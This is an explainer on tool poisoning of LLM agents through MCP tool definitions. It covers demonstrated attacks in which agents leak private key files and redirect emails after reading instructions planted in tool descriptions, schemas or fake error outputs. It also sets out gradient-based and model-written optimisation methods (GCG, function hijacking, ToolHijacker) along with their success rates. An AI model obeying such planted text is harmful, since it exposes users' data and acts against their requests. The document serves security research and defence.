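# Advanced tool poisoning: adversarial text in the tool descriptions that LLM agents read

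## How a language model reads tool definitions

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents in which someone writes a software tool's documentation so that a language model reading it acts against the user's interest. A large language model (LLM) only produces text, but it becomes an agent when a program around it carries out some of that text as actions, such as looking up the weather, sending an email or changing a file. Each action goes through a tool, and the model must rely on the tool's definition, which consists of the name, description and parameter schema (the list of inputs the tool accepts) written by the tool's maker. The ordinary attack puts a plain command in that definition. In October 2025 a security firm listed an "advanced" form, still at the research stage, in which the wording would steer the model without looking malicious. Whether this could work depends on how a definition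 gets from its author to the model and how the model uses it.

### One request, from tool list to tool call

Most research on the subject concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let servers offer tools to AI applications. MCP is now very common. In their July 2026 release notes, its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

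The Model Context Protocol (2026) defines three participants in a request. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools, running on the same machine or remotely. The client is a component of the host that maintains the host's connection to one server.

Suppose a user asks such an application whether it is raining in Lisbon. The client has already sent the weather server a `tools/list` request, and the server has answered with its tool definitions. A harmless one, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, might look like this:

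```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns today's temperature and rainfall for one city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The city's name, for example Lisbon"
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The application merges the tool definitions from all connected servers into one registry and puts them into the model's context, the text the model reads when it answers. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a single system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) from the tool definitions followed by the developer's own instructions. A third party's description of a weather tool therefore sits in the same block of text as the developer's rules for the agent.

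The model then writes a tool call with the name `get_weather` and the argument "Lisbon", but it doesn't run the tool itself. The application sends the call to the right server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the application adds the result to the context so that the model can write an answer. The protocol's designers intended the model to find and invoke tools on its own, though they recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call.

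*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven MCP clients and found that five did no static validation, meaning they did not inspect the tool definitions a server sent before passing them to the model. The paper notes that the MCP specification does not require clients to do so.

Large tool collections add a search step. Fifty definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* reports that a model picks tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 loaded. Anthropic's kit for building agents therefore now withholds most definitions by default. The agent gets a summary of the available tools, searches the catalogue when it needs something, and loads up to five matches. The search compares the query with tool names and descriptions, so a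 definition's wording can affect both whether the tool is shortlisted and whether the model then picks it. The search also protects the user a little, because a description that is never shortlisted has far less chance to influence the model.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives everything in its context as one sequence. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and the computation starts again. At each step, an operation called attention lets the model draw on some earlier tokens more than on others.

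A tool call comes out of this process like any other text. Its probability is a product of steps:

P(call | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the call. If an agent has two weather tools, the choice between them falls at the first token where their names differ, although a model that reasons in writing beforehand may have all but settled it by then.

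Changing a few words in a description can change which tool the model picks. Suppose that at this token the model gives the first tool a raw score of 2.0 and the second a raw score of 1.6, and ignore all other continuations. The standard rule for turning scores into probabilities raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives the first tool 60% and the second 40%. If the second tool's author then changes a few words of its description and its score rises by 0.8, the percentages swap. If the software always takes the most likely token, this request will now go to the second tool every time instead of the first.

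A language model has no separate channels for documentation and instructions, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In a prompt injection attack, a model treats outside text as an instruction. SQL injection is a similar, older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent it with properly built queries, which guarantee that the database never executes data as a command. Language models offer no such guarantee because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers train models to prioritize the developers' instructions and discount commands in material marked as data. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't create a boundary between data and instructions, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

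Any wording in a definition can therefore shift the choice, though most wordings probably do very little, and the effect of a given wording has to be measured. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant side experiment in *MCPTox*, a benchmark that tests tool poisoning with the tools of 45 real MCP servers. They took malicious commands that an older benchmark plants in the *results* of tools and moved them into descriptions. On the small model they tried, the moved commands almost never worked, while commands written for descriptions often did. Wang and colleagues suspect that a command in a result stands out because it is the latest thing in the context, whereas a command in a description is one line among many definitions, with no indication of when it applies.

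Harmless wording probably matters too, judging by the advice given to honest developers. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well its models use tools, and recommends at least three or four sentences on what a tool does, when to use it and when not to. It gives no figures to support this. But a good description already contains sentences that direct the model's behaviour, which makes it hard to separate documentation from persuasion.

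An attacker can search for words that raise a score instead of guessing them. Adversarial text is text found by search or optimisation because it changes a model's output, whatever it means to a human reader. The search is most efficient when the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the weights let the attacker compute a gradient, which measures, for each number, how strongly and in which direction the output would change if that number rose slightly. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which token substitutions to try and skip most of the rest.

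Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and black-box if the attacker sees only its answers. The makers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights, so outsiders can only make black-box attacks on them. An outsider can still optimise adversarial text against a substitute model they control and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model or query it wasn't optimised for. Much of the dispute about advanced tool poisoning is over how often transfer happens.

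### Ordinary tool poisoning

Ordinary tool poisoning needs no gradients or search. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term on 1 April 2025, with two demonstrations on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

In the first, Cursor connected to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description said that it added numbers, but the description also contained plain-English instructions for the model to read certain private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents in an extra parameter. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full arguments, and the key was in the hidden part.

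In the second, more instructive demonstration, a trusted server supplied an email tool, and a malicious server again supplied a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description gave a false rule about how the agent must address emails. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker. The agent didn't need to call the adding tool, because the application had already put the tool's description in the same context as everything else. An audit of which tools ran would have shown only the trusted email tool.

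Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on one application and gave no success rates, so its results show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Attackers can also plant instructions outside the description. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) moved the instruction to other parts of the schema in four trials on Cursor. The agent carried it out in two of them. In the other two, Cursor's format checks rejected the call, in one case after the model had tried to comply. A reviewer who reads only descriptions would miss these instructions.

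A tool definition can change after someone has approved it. MCP lets a server announce that its tool list has changed, and the client normally then requests the new list. This is useful because tools gain functions and go out of service, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refreshes the list automatically. But a server can use the same mechanism to show a clean description at installation and a poisoned one a month later. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to malicious updates, a long-standing problem in public software libraries.

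Microsoft (2026) gave an illustrative example set in a finance department. A company has approved an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but an update to its description adds an instruction for the agent to attach a summary of unpaid invoices to its next request. In configurations where a changed description does not trigger a new approval, the update takes effect immediately. Microsoft named no victim, but each step uses an ordinary feature working as intended. Invariant Labs proposed that the client store a digital fingerprint of the approved definition and check the current definition against it before use. This catches later changes but not a definition that was already malicious when approved.

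### What counts as success

An attack through a tool definition can have three outcomes, and studies often measure only one. The model may choose the attacker's tool over a competitor's. It may misuse another tool, for example by reading a private file unrelated to the user's request. Or it may call the correct tool with the wrong arguments, such as sending an email to the wrong address.

The first can look harmless. If the attacker's weather tool returns the right weather, the user sees no loss, but the attacker gains the traffic, perhaps a fee per call, any data in the request, and a chance to insert their own text into the result. The other two do direct damage and can happen even if the attacker's tool never runs.

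Researchers summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This definition is loose, as an invented example shows. An agent has two weather tools of equal quality, one legitimate and one belonging to an attacker. A researcher sends 100 weather requests, then changes only the description of the attacker's tool and sends the same 100 requests again.

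| Outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls the honest tool | 55 | 20 |
| Model calls the attacker's tool | 41 | 76 |
| Model makes no valid call | 4 | 4 |

The result can be correctly reported in four ways. The simplest is a success rate of 76%, because the attacker's tool received 76 of the 100 requests. Leaving out the four invalid outputs makes the rate 76 of 96, or 79%. But the attacker's tool was already getting 41 requests before the wording changed, so a gain of 35 percentage points is a fairer description of the new wording's effect. The researcher could also count only the 55 requests that first went to the honest tool. If 37 of those switched to the attacker's tool (and two other requests switched the other way), the rate is 67%.

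Even the 35-point increase may overstate the effect of the adversarial text. Suppose a clearer, honest rewrite of the same description would have raised the count from 41 to 60. Then 19 of the extra calls come from better documentation, and only 16 from anything adversarial. A careful study therefore includes an honest rewrite as a control. It also varies the order of the tools, in case the model tends to choose whichever comes first, and uses enough requests to limit random error. With a fresh sample of 100 requests, the measured rate could differ from a true rate of 41% by about ten points in either direction through chance alone.

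Baselines matter much less for the other two outcomes. An agent answering a question about the weather will almost never read a login key without an attack, so nearly every such read is caused by the attack.

Definitions of success differ at least as much in actual studies as in the example. Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing successes by valid outputs, and they count a success only when the model misuses a legitimate tool or its arguments. They count a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because they do not consider it stealthy, and such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed. By that rule, all 76 calls to the attacker's weather tool would be failures, but a study of tool selection would count them as successes.

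## What the threat lists claim, and on what basis

The security firm Adversa AI put forward the advanced form of tool poisoning in *MCP Security* (October 2025), a ranked list of 25 vulnerabilities in MCP systems. The list gives no success rate for the attack. It ranks "Advanced Tool Poisoning (ATPA)" fifteenth and ordinary tool poisoning third. Many of the other vulnerabilities, such as missing authentication, are familiar from ordinary software.

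### The entry

Adversa AI describes an attacker who uses adversarial machine learning (designing inputs that make a model go wrong) to write a tool definition that exploits a model's biases. The attacker could do this by manipulating attention, abusing quirks of tokenisation, or using weaknesses specific to one model. The agent would then call tools incorrectly, even though the definition would not look obviously malicious. The firm expects an attack to take days to weeks of research by attackers such as states and well-funded criminal groups. It labels the threat "Research Phase", describes detection as "Currently impossible", and knows of no defence.

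The entry contains no example of such a definition, names no model, and cites no experiment or other work. Most of the list's detailed entries also lack references, though the one on ordinary tool poisoning cites Invariant Labs' report. Adversa AI counts its own security tests at large companies and interviews with experts among its sources, so it could have had unpublished evidence, but its description of the threat as "mainly theoretical" suggests that it had none.

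The firm also says that ordinary tool poisoning had a 100% success rate in tests, but the one source it cites for this gave no success rates. It says that advanced poisoning alters the model's fundamental behaviour, but a tool definition only adds text to the context and doesn't change the model's weights. Any effect would carry over to a new session only if the application loaded the same definition again.

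The position of fifteenth shouldn't carry much weight either. Adversa AI ranks threats by a composite score:

rank score = 40% impact + 30% exploitability + 20% prevalence + 10% remediation complexity

The formula doesn't include the strength of the evidence, so a threat can rank high without anyone having tried it. Readers can't recompute the score, because the firm publishes a number only for impact. ATPA's impact score is 7 out of 10, which is high on the list's own scale and labeled "High" in the summary table, but "Medium" in the detailed entry. The firm rates the attack "Complex" to carry out, although it defines a harder category, "Very Complex", for attacks that are theoretical or need a state's resources. These are probably drafting slips, but they don't suggest a careful assessment.

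Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Its companion article, *Why MCP Security Issues Are Growing*, ends by offering to "red-team" customers' AI systems, which means attacking them with permission to find weaknesses. A threat that nobody can currently detect is good advertising for that service. The threat may still be real, but the firm's interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone else. The article sorts 40 sources into 12 root causes and includes only flaws with concrete evidence, such as a working demonstration. Adversarial text has no category of its own there, but this proves little, since it would probably fall under "Untrusted Context Injection", where the firm also put ordinary tool poisoning.

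### Two attacks with one name

Kosman, a researcher at the security firm CyberArk, had coined the name ATPA four months earlier for a different attack, which works through a tool's output. In the simplest example, a calculator has a harmless definition but returns a false error message when the agent calls it. The message contains an instruction to supply the contents of a private key file before the sum can go ahead. The agent treats this as a normal step in fixing the error, reads the file with another tool, and calls the calculator again with the contents included. The calculator then returns the right answer, and the user sees nothing wrong.

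In a more elaborate version, the false error comes from an outside weather service that the tool calls. The tool's own code is then clean too, and the service can respond normally until it detects real use. Kosman showed an agent complying but gave no success rates.

Kosman's false error is a request in plain English that escapes inspection because it arrives after the tool definition has passed review. Adversa AI's adversarial text would sit in the definition, where anyone could read it, but its wording would not reveal the attack. Kosman recommends monitoring for tools that ask for information in their output, which could catch the false error but would miss adversarial text in a definition.

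Adversa AI seems to have mixed up Kosman's attack with one based on adversarial machine learning. Its detailed entry lists alternative names that fit adversarial machine learning, such as "Adversarial Tool Injection". Its summary table instead lists "Dynamic Output Poisoning" (which fits Kosman's attack), "Runtime Tool Mutation" (which sounds like a rug pull) and "Full Schema Manipulation".

The last of these names resembles full-schema poisoning, Kosman's term for placing instructions anywhere in a tool's schema. One of the two successful trials on Cursor put the instruction in an invented extra field. The other left the description clean and used only a parameter whose name described the contents of a private key file. That trial is Kosman's closest result to the advanced form, because the definition contained no explicit instruction to the agent. But Kosman wrote the name by hand, and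 it would probably have made a reviewer suspicious.

The summary table also has a link for each vulnerability. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's co-founder, said in SecurityWeek's *Top 25 MCP Vulnerabilities Reveal How AI Agents Can Be Exploited* that these links default to the first description of the vulnerability. For anything called ATPA, that would be Kosman's article, which demonstrates an attack through poisoned tool outputs rather than adversarial tool definitions. Other claims that someone has demonstrated ATPA may likewise be true only of poisoned outputs.

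### The score of 21.5

In March 2026, Huang and colleagues at the New York Institute of Technology scored 57 threats to MCP systems using DREAD, a Microsoft method that adds up five ratings of up to 10 each. They gave advanced tool poisoning 21.5 out of 50 (medium) and ordinary tool poisoning 46.5 (critical).

| Rating | What it measures | Advanced | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Harm if the attack succeeds | 8 | 10 |
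| Reproducibility | How easily an attacker can repeat it | 5 | 7.5 |
| Exploitability | How little skill or equipment it takes | 2.5 | 9 |
| Affected users | How many people it could reach | 6 | 10 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find the weakness | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 21.5 | 46.5 |

The zero refers to how hard the weakness is for an attacker to find, not how hard the attack is for a defender to detect, though the two are easy to confuse. A zero lowers the total, whereas an attack that defenders could never notice would be more dangerous and should raise it.

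The zero also accounts for 10 of the 25 points that separate the two attacks. It is questionable because Huang and colleagues' scale gives a publicly known threat an 8, and Adversa AI had published this one five months earlier. With an 8, the total would be 29.5, and the threat would move from medium to high. The difficulty of finding wording that works on a given model is a possible defense of the zero, but it already lowers the exploitability rating.

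The damage ratings are puzzling too. Huang and colleagues define an 8 as the compromise of individuals' non-sensitive data, and a 10 as the destruction of data or systems or the loss of availability. But the harm depends on what the agent does. Deleting a folder does the same damage whether adversarial text or a plain command led the agent to do it. The exploitability levels come from web security and fit tool poisoning badly. Ordinary tool poisoning gets a 9, the level for attacks that need a web application proxy (a program for intercepting web traffic), although Invariant Labs' attack needed only a few sentences of English.

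More importantly, Huang and colleagues' score of 21.5 mostly restates Adversa AI's judgement, so the threat's appearance in both places is not independent evidence. Huang and colleagues based their ranking of threats to the model on the firm's severity scores, and they acknowledge that their scoring is subjective. They ran experiments on seven clients, but with plain-language commands rather than adversarial text.

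### Other lists

Several later classifications have no entry for the attack. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) kept a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. The 38 categories that passed include full-schema poisoning and preference manipulation, which biases an agent's choice of tool and which Adversa AI had called theoretical. Shen and colleagues have no category for adversarially optimised definitions, although they cite both Adversa AI and CyberArk. They may have seen ATPA as a variety of description poisoning, the category for which they cite Adversa AI, so its absence does not show that it failed their test.

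Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sorted 49 attacks by the part of the system that ought to stop them. The nearest to ATPA are preference manipulation, selection inducement and deceptive metadata. All three steer the agent's choice, but none involves searching for adversarial text. They also tabulated which of 13 defences cover which attacks, counting an attack as covered if a defence's design puts it in a position to stop the attack, whether or not anyone had measured if it would.

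In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (November 2026) merged the earlier classifications into 25 classes. Poisoned tool results, which are what Kosman means by ATPA, have a separate class, but no class covers optimised adversarial text. Shaikh and Montaruli do mention earlier work in which Fu and colleagues optimised prompts that weren't natural language and used them to make agents leak data. Those prompts reached the agent as its input, not through a tool definition. Shaikh and Montaruli regard the technique as a potential further attack route, which they did not test.

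An attack's absence from these lists is weak evidence that it doesn't work, since the compilers mostly collected what others had already shown. But because ATPA is absent, evidence that it works has to come from experiments rather than agreement among experts.

### Six claims to test

Adversa AI's entry makes several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. For example, adversarial wording might reliably redirect models, and filters might catch it just as reliably. At least six of the claims are specific enough to test.

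1. Wording alone can redirect the model. A study that uses an honest rewrite as its control can test this. The entry describes agents that call tools *incorrectly*, so extra calls to a tool that does its job properly would support the claim only in part.

2. The wording works through attention. This is harder to establish than it sounds. The model reads all text through attention, so almost any change of wording will change the attention weights, whether or not those weights explain the choice. It would be more convincing to alter the attention directly and see whether the model then picks a different tool.

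3. Tokenisation offers a route. The cleanest test would compare definitions that read the same to a person but split into different tokens. Invisible characters and lookalike letters don't settle the matter by themselves, because an attacker can use them merely to hide a plain command or imitate a trusted name. The firm's own entry on ordinary tool poisoning already includes both.

4. The weaknesses are specific to one model. Tests of transfer bear on this directly. If the claim is true, it limits the attacker, who often won't know which model will read the definition. Easy transfer would make the claim false and the attack more dangerous.

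5. Nothing looks malicious. It depends on who is looking, since a user skimming an approval dialog, a security engineer and an automatic filter will notice different things. An absence of readable commands is also not enough. Fu and colleagues' prompts contained no readable instruction, but a string that isn't language would look odd in the documentation of a weather tool.

6. Neither detection nor defence works. Of the six, this is the easiest to refute. One detector that caught a useful share of adversarial definitions, without flagging many honest ones, would be enough to refute the half about detection, whereas no number of failed detectors could prove it. Defence doesn't have to depend on detection, either. An agent without permission to read private files can't leak them, however clever the description. Adversa AI itself recommends, elsewhere in the same document, that developers sign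 tool definitions and keep material of different trust levels in separate contexts. Neither measure requires anyone to recognise adversarial text.

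## Experiments that use a model's gradients

If some wordings exploit a weakness of one particular model, the most direct way to find them is to compute them from that model's weights. At least two groups of researchers have done this with tool definitions, both by adapting a method first used on chatbots. One group produced strings that make a model call a tool for the wrong job, but these strings mostly fail on other models. The other produced descriptions that make a model choose a tool over its competitors, and these also worked on models the researchers had not optimised against.

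### Gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They wanted to make chatbots answer harmful requests they normally refuse. They added a 20-token suffix to the request, and a program changed the suffix until the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. A model that begins that way usually goes on to give the harmful answer.

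The program needs a number that shows how close it is to success. GCG uses a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model produces the attacker's target output:

loss = −log P(target output | context)

If the model gives the target output a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91. Raising the probability to 0.90 cuts the loss to 0.11, and a probability of 1 would bring it to 0. For a target output of several tokens, the loss is the sum of the tokens' losses.

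With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and trying them all would take 640,000 runs of the model at every step. The gradient gives a rough estimate of every swap's effect from one computation. Zou and colleagues' program used these estimates to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It still had to check swaps by running the model, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a token is a larger one. At each step, the program ran the model on 512 swaps picked at random from the shortlist and kept the one with the lowest loss. It repeated this for 500 steps.

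An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but considered only one position at each step. When the goal was to make Vicuna 7B, a small open model, output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

An attacker rarely knows what a user will ask, and so wants one string that works on many queries. The usual solution is to add up the losses. For a string *s* and *n* queries, the program lowers

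L(s) = −log P(target | query 1, s) − log P(target | query 2, s) − … − log P(target | query n, s)

Suppose one string gives the target output a probability of 0.90 on one query and 0.02 on another. Its total loss is 0.11 + 3.91 = 4.02. A second string with a probability of 0.50 on both queries has a total loss of 1.39. The program therefore selects the second string, because one very low probability adds more loss than two moderate ones. With this method, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. The suffix worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones.

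Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on 34.3% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and none to Claude 2. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but two of the observations still matter for tool definitions. Transfer rose during the first half of the search and then fell even though the loss was still decreasing, which suggests that the later swaps fitted peculiarities of the models used in the search. Zou and colleagues also suspected that the suffixes did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

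*OTora* (2026) applies the same kind of search to agents. It describes strings that lead an agent to call a tool that visits an attacker's website, although the strings sit in the user's instruction or in material the agent reads while working, not in a tool definition. The method can also run without the weights if a provider's API reports the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so closed models may be vulnerable to a version of it too.

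### The function hijacking attack

In *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026) put the adversarial string in a tool's description. Their attacker controls only that description and cannot see the user's query, but has a copy of the model's weights and can prepare the string in advance. They left the tool's name and parameters unchanged because other software may depend on them, whereas only the model uses the description.

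The attacked tool doesn't have to suit the request. In one demonstration, the user asked for a new repository (a project folder) on GitHub, and the model called a tool that deletes repositories. In another, the user asked for a list of channels on the messaging service Slack, and the model posted a message instead. Both demonstrations used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and Belkhiter and colleagues had to add the deletion tool to the GitHub server themselves. Still, both clearly fit Adversa AI's entry, which describes an agent that calls tools incorrectly because of a description that contains no readable command. The strings do look suspicious, though, because they are jumbles of word fragments, symbols and scraps of code.

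The target output was only the beginning of a call, up to the tool's name, because a model that has written the name normally fills in suitable arguments. Three of the five models tested can reason in writing before they call a tool, and that reasoning might lead them back to the correct tool. For these models, the target output started with an empty reasoning section, so the string also had to make them skip their reasoning.

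The main test used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. Each task has a user query and two to four functions (the benchmark's word for tools), one of which is correct. Belkhiter and colleagues listed the correct function first and the attacked one second, and optimised a separate 60-token string for each task. Llama 3.2 3B called the attacked function in 97% of tasks, Mistral 7B in 99%, Qwen3 1.7B in 100%, Qwen3 8B in 70% and Qwen3 14B in 82%. Without an attack, the models chose the correct function 88 to 100% of the time, so few of these calls can be ordinary mistakes.

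The success rates fall to between 65% and 92% if the call must also have the right number and type of arguments. The application would probably reject a call with the wrong number or type.

Belkhiter and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on the two larger Qwen models to the extra work of suppressing their reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 1.7B also reasons and the attack worked on it every time. Larger models may be harder to attack this way, or may just need a longer search, but three models from one family are too few to tell.

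Several features of the set-up affected how hard the search was. The researchers studied them on Llama 3.2 3B:

- **String length.** Strings of 10 tokens reached 65% success within 500 steps, while strings of 60 tokens worked on almost every task. Even the longer strings made up only about 5% of the text the model read.
- **Position.** The search took fewer steps when the attacked function came first in the list. Belkhiter and colleagues suspect that early tokens receive more attention, but they did not measure it. The model may also simply lean towards the first function it reads.
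- **Number of functions.** Each extra function on the list made the search longer.
- **Meaning.** The search was slightly quicker when the attacked function's name was closer in meaning to the query, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The string seems to work mostly without help from the function's actual purpose.

An attacker also needs the string to keep working when the tool list changes. On one task, Belkhiter and colleagues tested finished strings by adding unrelated functions to the list. The attack usually worked with up to three additions but became unreliable with five or more. They then optimised a string over four versions of the list, with two to five functions each, and its success rate stayed above 85% even with 25 additions. This was a single task on a small model, so it doesn't show that most strings can be made this robust. None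 of the tests included a retriever that shortlists tools first, and a description full of nonsense might not make the shortlist.

### One string for many queries

A real attacker would have little use for a separate string for every query, so Belkhiter and colleagues also used the summed loss. These results better reflect the threat. For each task, they had a language model write ten queries that needed the same correct function but with different arguments, such as another city or number. They optimised one string on these ten queries and tested it on ten rewordings of the original query.

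On the queries used in the search, the strings succeeded 100% of the time with Mistral 7B, 95.5% with Qwen3 1.7B and 66.7% with Qwen3 8B. On the held-out rewordings, the rates were 81.9%, 72.7% and 62.5%. Those rates are for software that always takes the model's most likely token. With some randomness in the choice, as in most real applications, success on the queries used in the search fell to 94.3%, 89.5% and 52.5%.

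The held-out queries still called for the same function as the others. When the researchers tested the strings on Llama 3.2 3B with queries that called for a different function, the attack failed. It worked across several kinds of request only if the search for the strings had included them. This can help an attacker, because a string that affects only one topic is harder to notice, but the attacker has to guess the topic.

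### A well-written function did as well

Belkhiter and colleagues compared their strings with a much simpler attack, which they call function injection. They asked a language model to write a new function that would fit the user's query and appeal to the agent more than the existing ones. This attack needs no gradients and produces no strange text. In one version, a model wrote the function in a single attempt from the query alone. In another, a model revised the function over ten rounds, using feedback on which queries had led the agent to choose it. The results on the held-out queries were as follows.

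| Model | Adversarial string | Function written in one attempt | Function revised over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.9% | 86.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning off | 72.7% | 82.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning on | 72.7% | 67.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 62.5% | 79.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 62.5% | 72.8% | 64.1% |

In every row, at least one of the newly written functions beat the adversarial string. The string also took far longer to find. For Qwen3 8B, a 1,000-step search took about 54 hours per task on two data-centre processors, while the ten rounds of rewriting took about 23 minutes and cost less than half a US cent.

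Adversarial strings still have a use, because they make the model call a function that openly does something other than what the user asked for. The written function claims to do the requested job, so calling it may be a sensible choice given what the model can see, and it causes harm only if the attacker's code does something else.

The held-out test is also unusually favourable to the written functions, because the single-attempt version was apparently based on the original query, and the held-out queries reworded that query with the same details. On queries with different details, that version succeeded only 31 to 52% of the time, against 67 to 100% for the string, although the search had optimised the string on those queries. In the earlier single-query test, agents called the written functions with valid arguments in only 47 to 59% of tasks, a lower rate than for the strings on every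 model.

The most useful comparison is with preference manipulation, in which the attacker rewrites an existing tool's description in an exaggerated, advertising style. On the 200 tasks, this attack succeeded at most 10% of the time and usually 2% or less. Belkhiter and colleagues also tested their copy of the attack in the setting its inventors had used, where all the available tools do the same job, and it worked as reported. Persuasive wording can therefore influence the choice between equivalent tools, but it almost never got these small models to choose a tool that doesn't do the job, whereas an adversarial string did in most cases.

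This is the best evidence in these experiments that wording alone can redirect a model, but it applies only to attackers who have the model's weights.

### Moving the strings to other models

The attack loses most of its effectiveness without access to the target model's weights. Belkhiter and colleagues took the strings they had optimised for many queries on one model and tried them on other models.

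| String optimised on | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 16.3% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.2% | 95.5% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.7% | 16.5% | 66.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this transfer is real. Mistral 7B chose the correct function on 98.6% of these queries without an attack, so ordinary mistakes can't explain a rate of 11 or 16%. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3 1.7B, which got almost 10% of the queries wrong without an attack when it did not reason. A random string of the same length would have been a useful control, because 60 tokens of nonsense might confuse a model even if they weren't optimised.

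Strings optimised on Mistral 7B did slightly better on Qwen3 8B and 14B than strings optimised on Qwen3 1.7B, even though the Qwen3 models share a developer and a design. That doesn't fit well with Zou and colleagues' idea that transfer depends on how closely the models are related. Belkhiter and colleagues did not test any closed commercial model. They also did not optimise a string on several models at once, which they suggest as a next step.

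### ToolHijacker

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, instead assumed an attacker who knows which task to target, such as finding pictures of space, but has no access to the agent. The attacker can't see the agent's tools, users' queries, model or retriever, and can't send it test questions. In their attack, ToolHijacker, the attacker therefore invents some queries and competing tools, sets up a substitute retriever and a substitute model, optimises a tool description on them, and publishes the tool.

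Shi and colleagues split the description into two parts. The retrieval part makes the tool look relevant so that the retriever shortlists it. The retriever turns the query and each tool's text into lists of numbers, then shortlists the tools whose numbers are most similar to the query's. The selection part follows the retrieval part in the description and makes the model pick the tool from the shortlist.

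They built each part in two ways. In the gradient-free version, a language model reads the invented queries and writes a summary of what a tool for them would do, which becomes the retrieval part. For the selection part, a language model writes variants of a sentence, tests them on the substitute model, and develops the ones that win most often. In the gradient-based version, a program swaps tokens in both parts. For the retrieval part it raises the average similarity to the queries. For the selection part it lowers a loss with three terms:

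L = L₁ + 2.0 × L₂ + 0.1 × L₃

L₁ is minus the log of the probability of the complete answer that selects the attacker's tool. L₂ is the same quantity for the tool's name alone, which puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most. L₃ measures how odd the selection part is as text. It is the log of the perplexity, calculated by averaging minus the log of the probability that the substitute model assigns to each token in that part. L₃ is 2.3 if the tokens have a typical probability of 0.1 (a perplexity of 10), and 6.9 if the typical probability is 0.001 (a perplexity of 1,000). The program adds up the total over all the invented queries, which it brings in gradually, and places the tool at different points in the list.

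Shi and colleagues tested ten tasks in each of two collections, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650 tools after they cleaned it), with 100 queries per task. The substitute model was Llama 3.3 70B for the gradient-free version and Llama 3 8B for the gradient-based one. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool.

| Target model | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
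|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.2% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.0% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 99.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.4% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | 92.8% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
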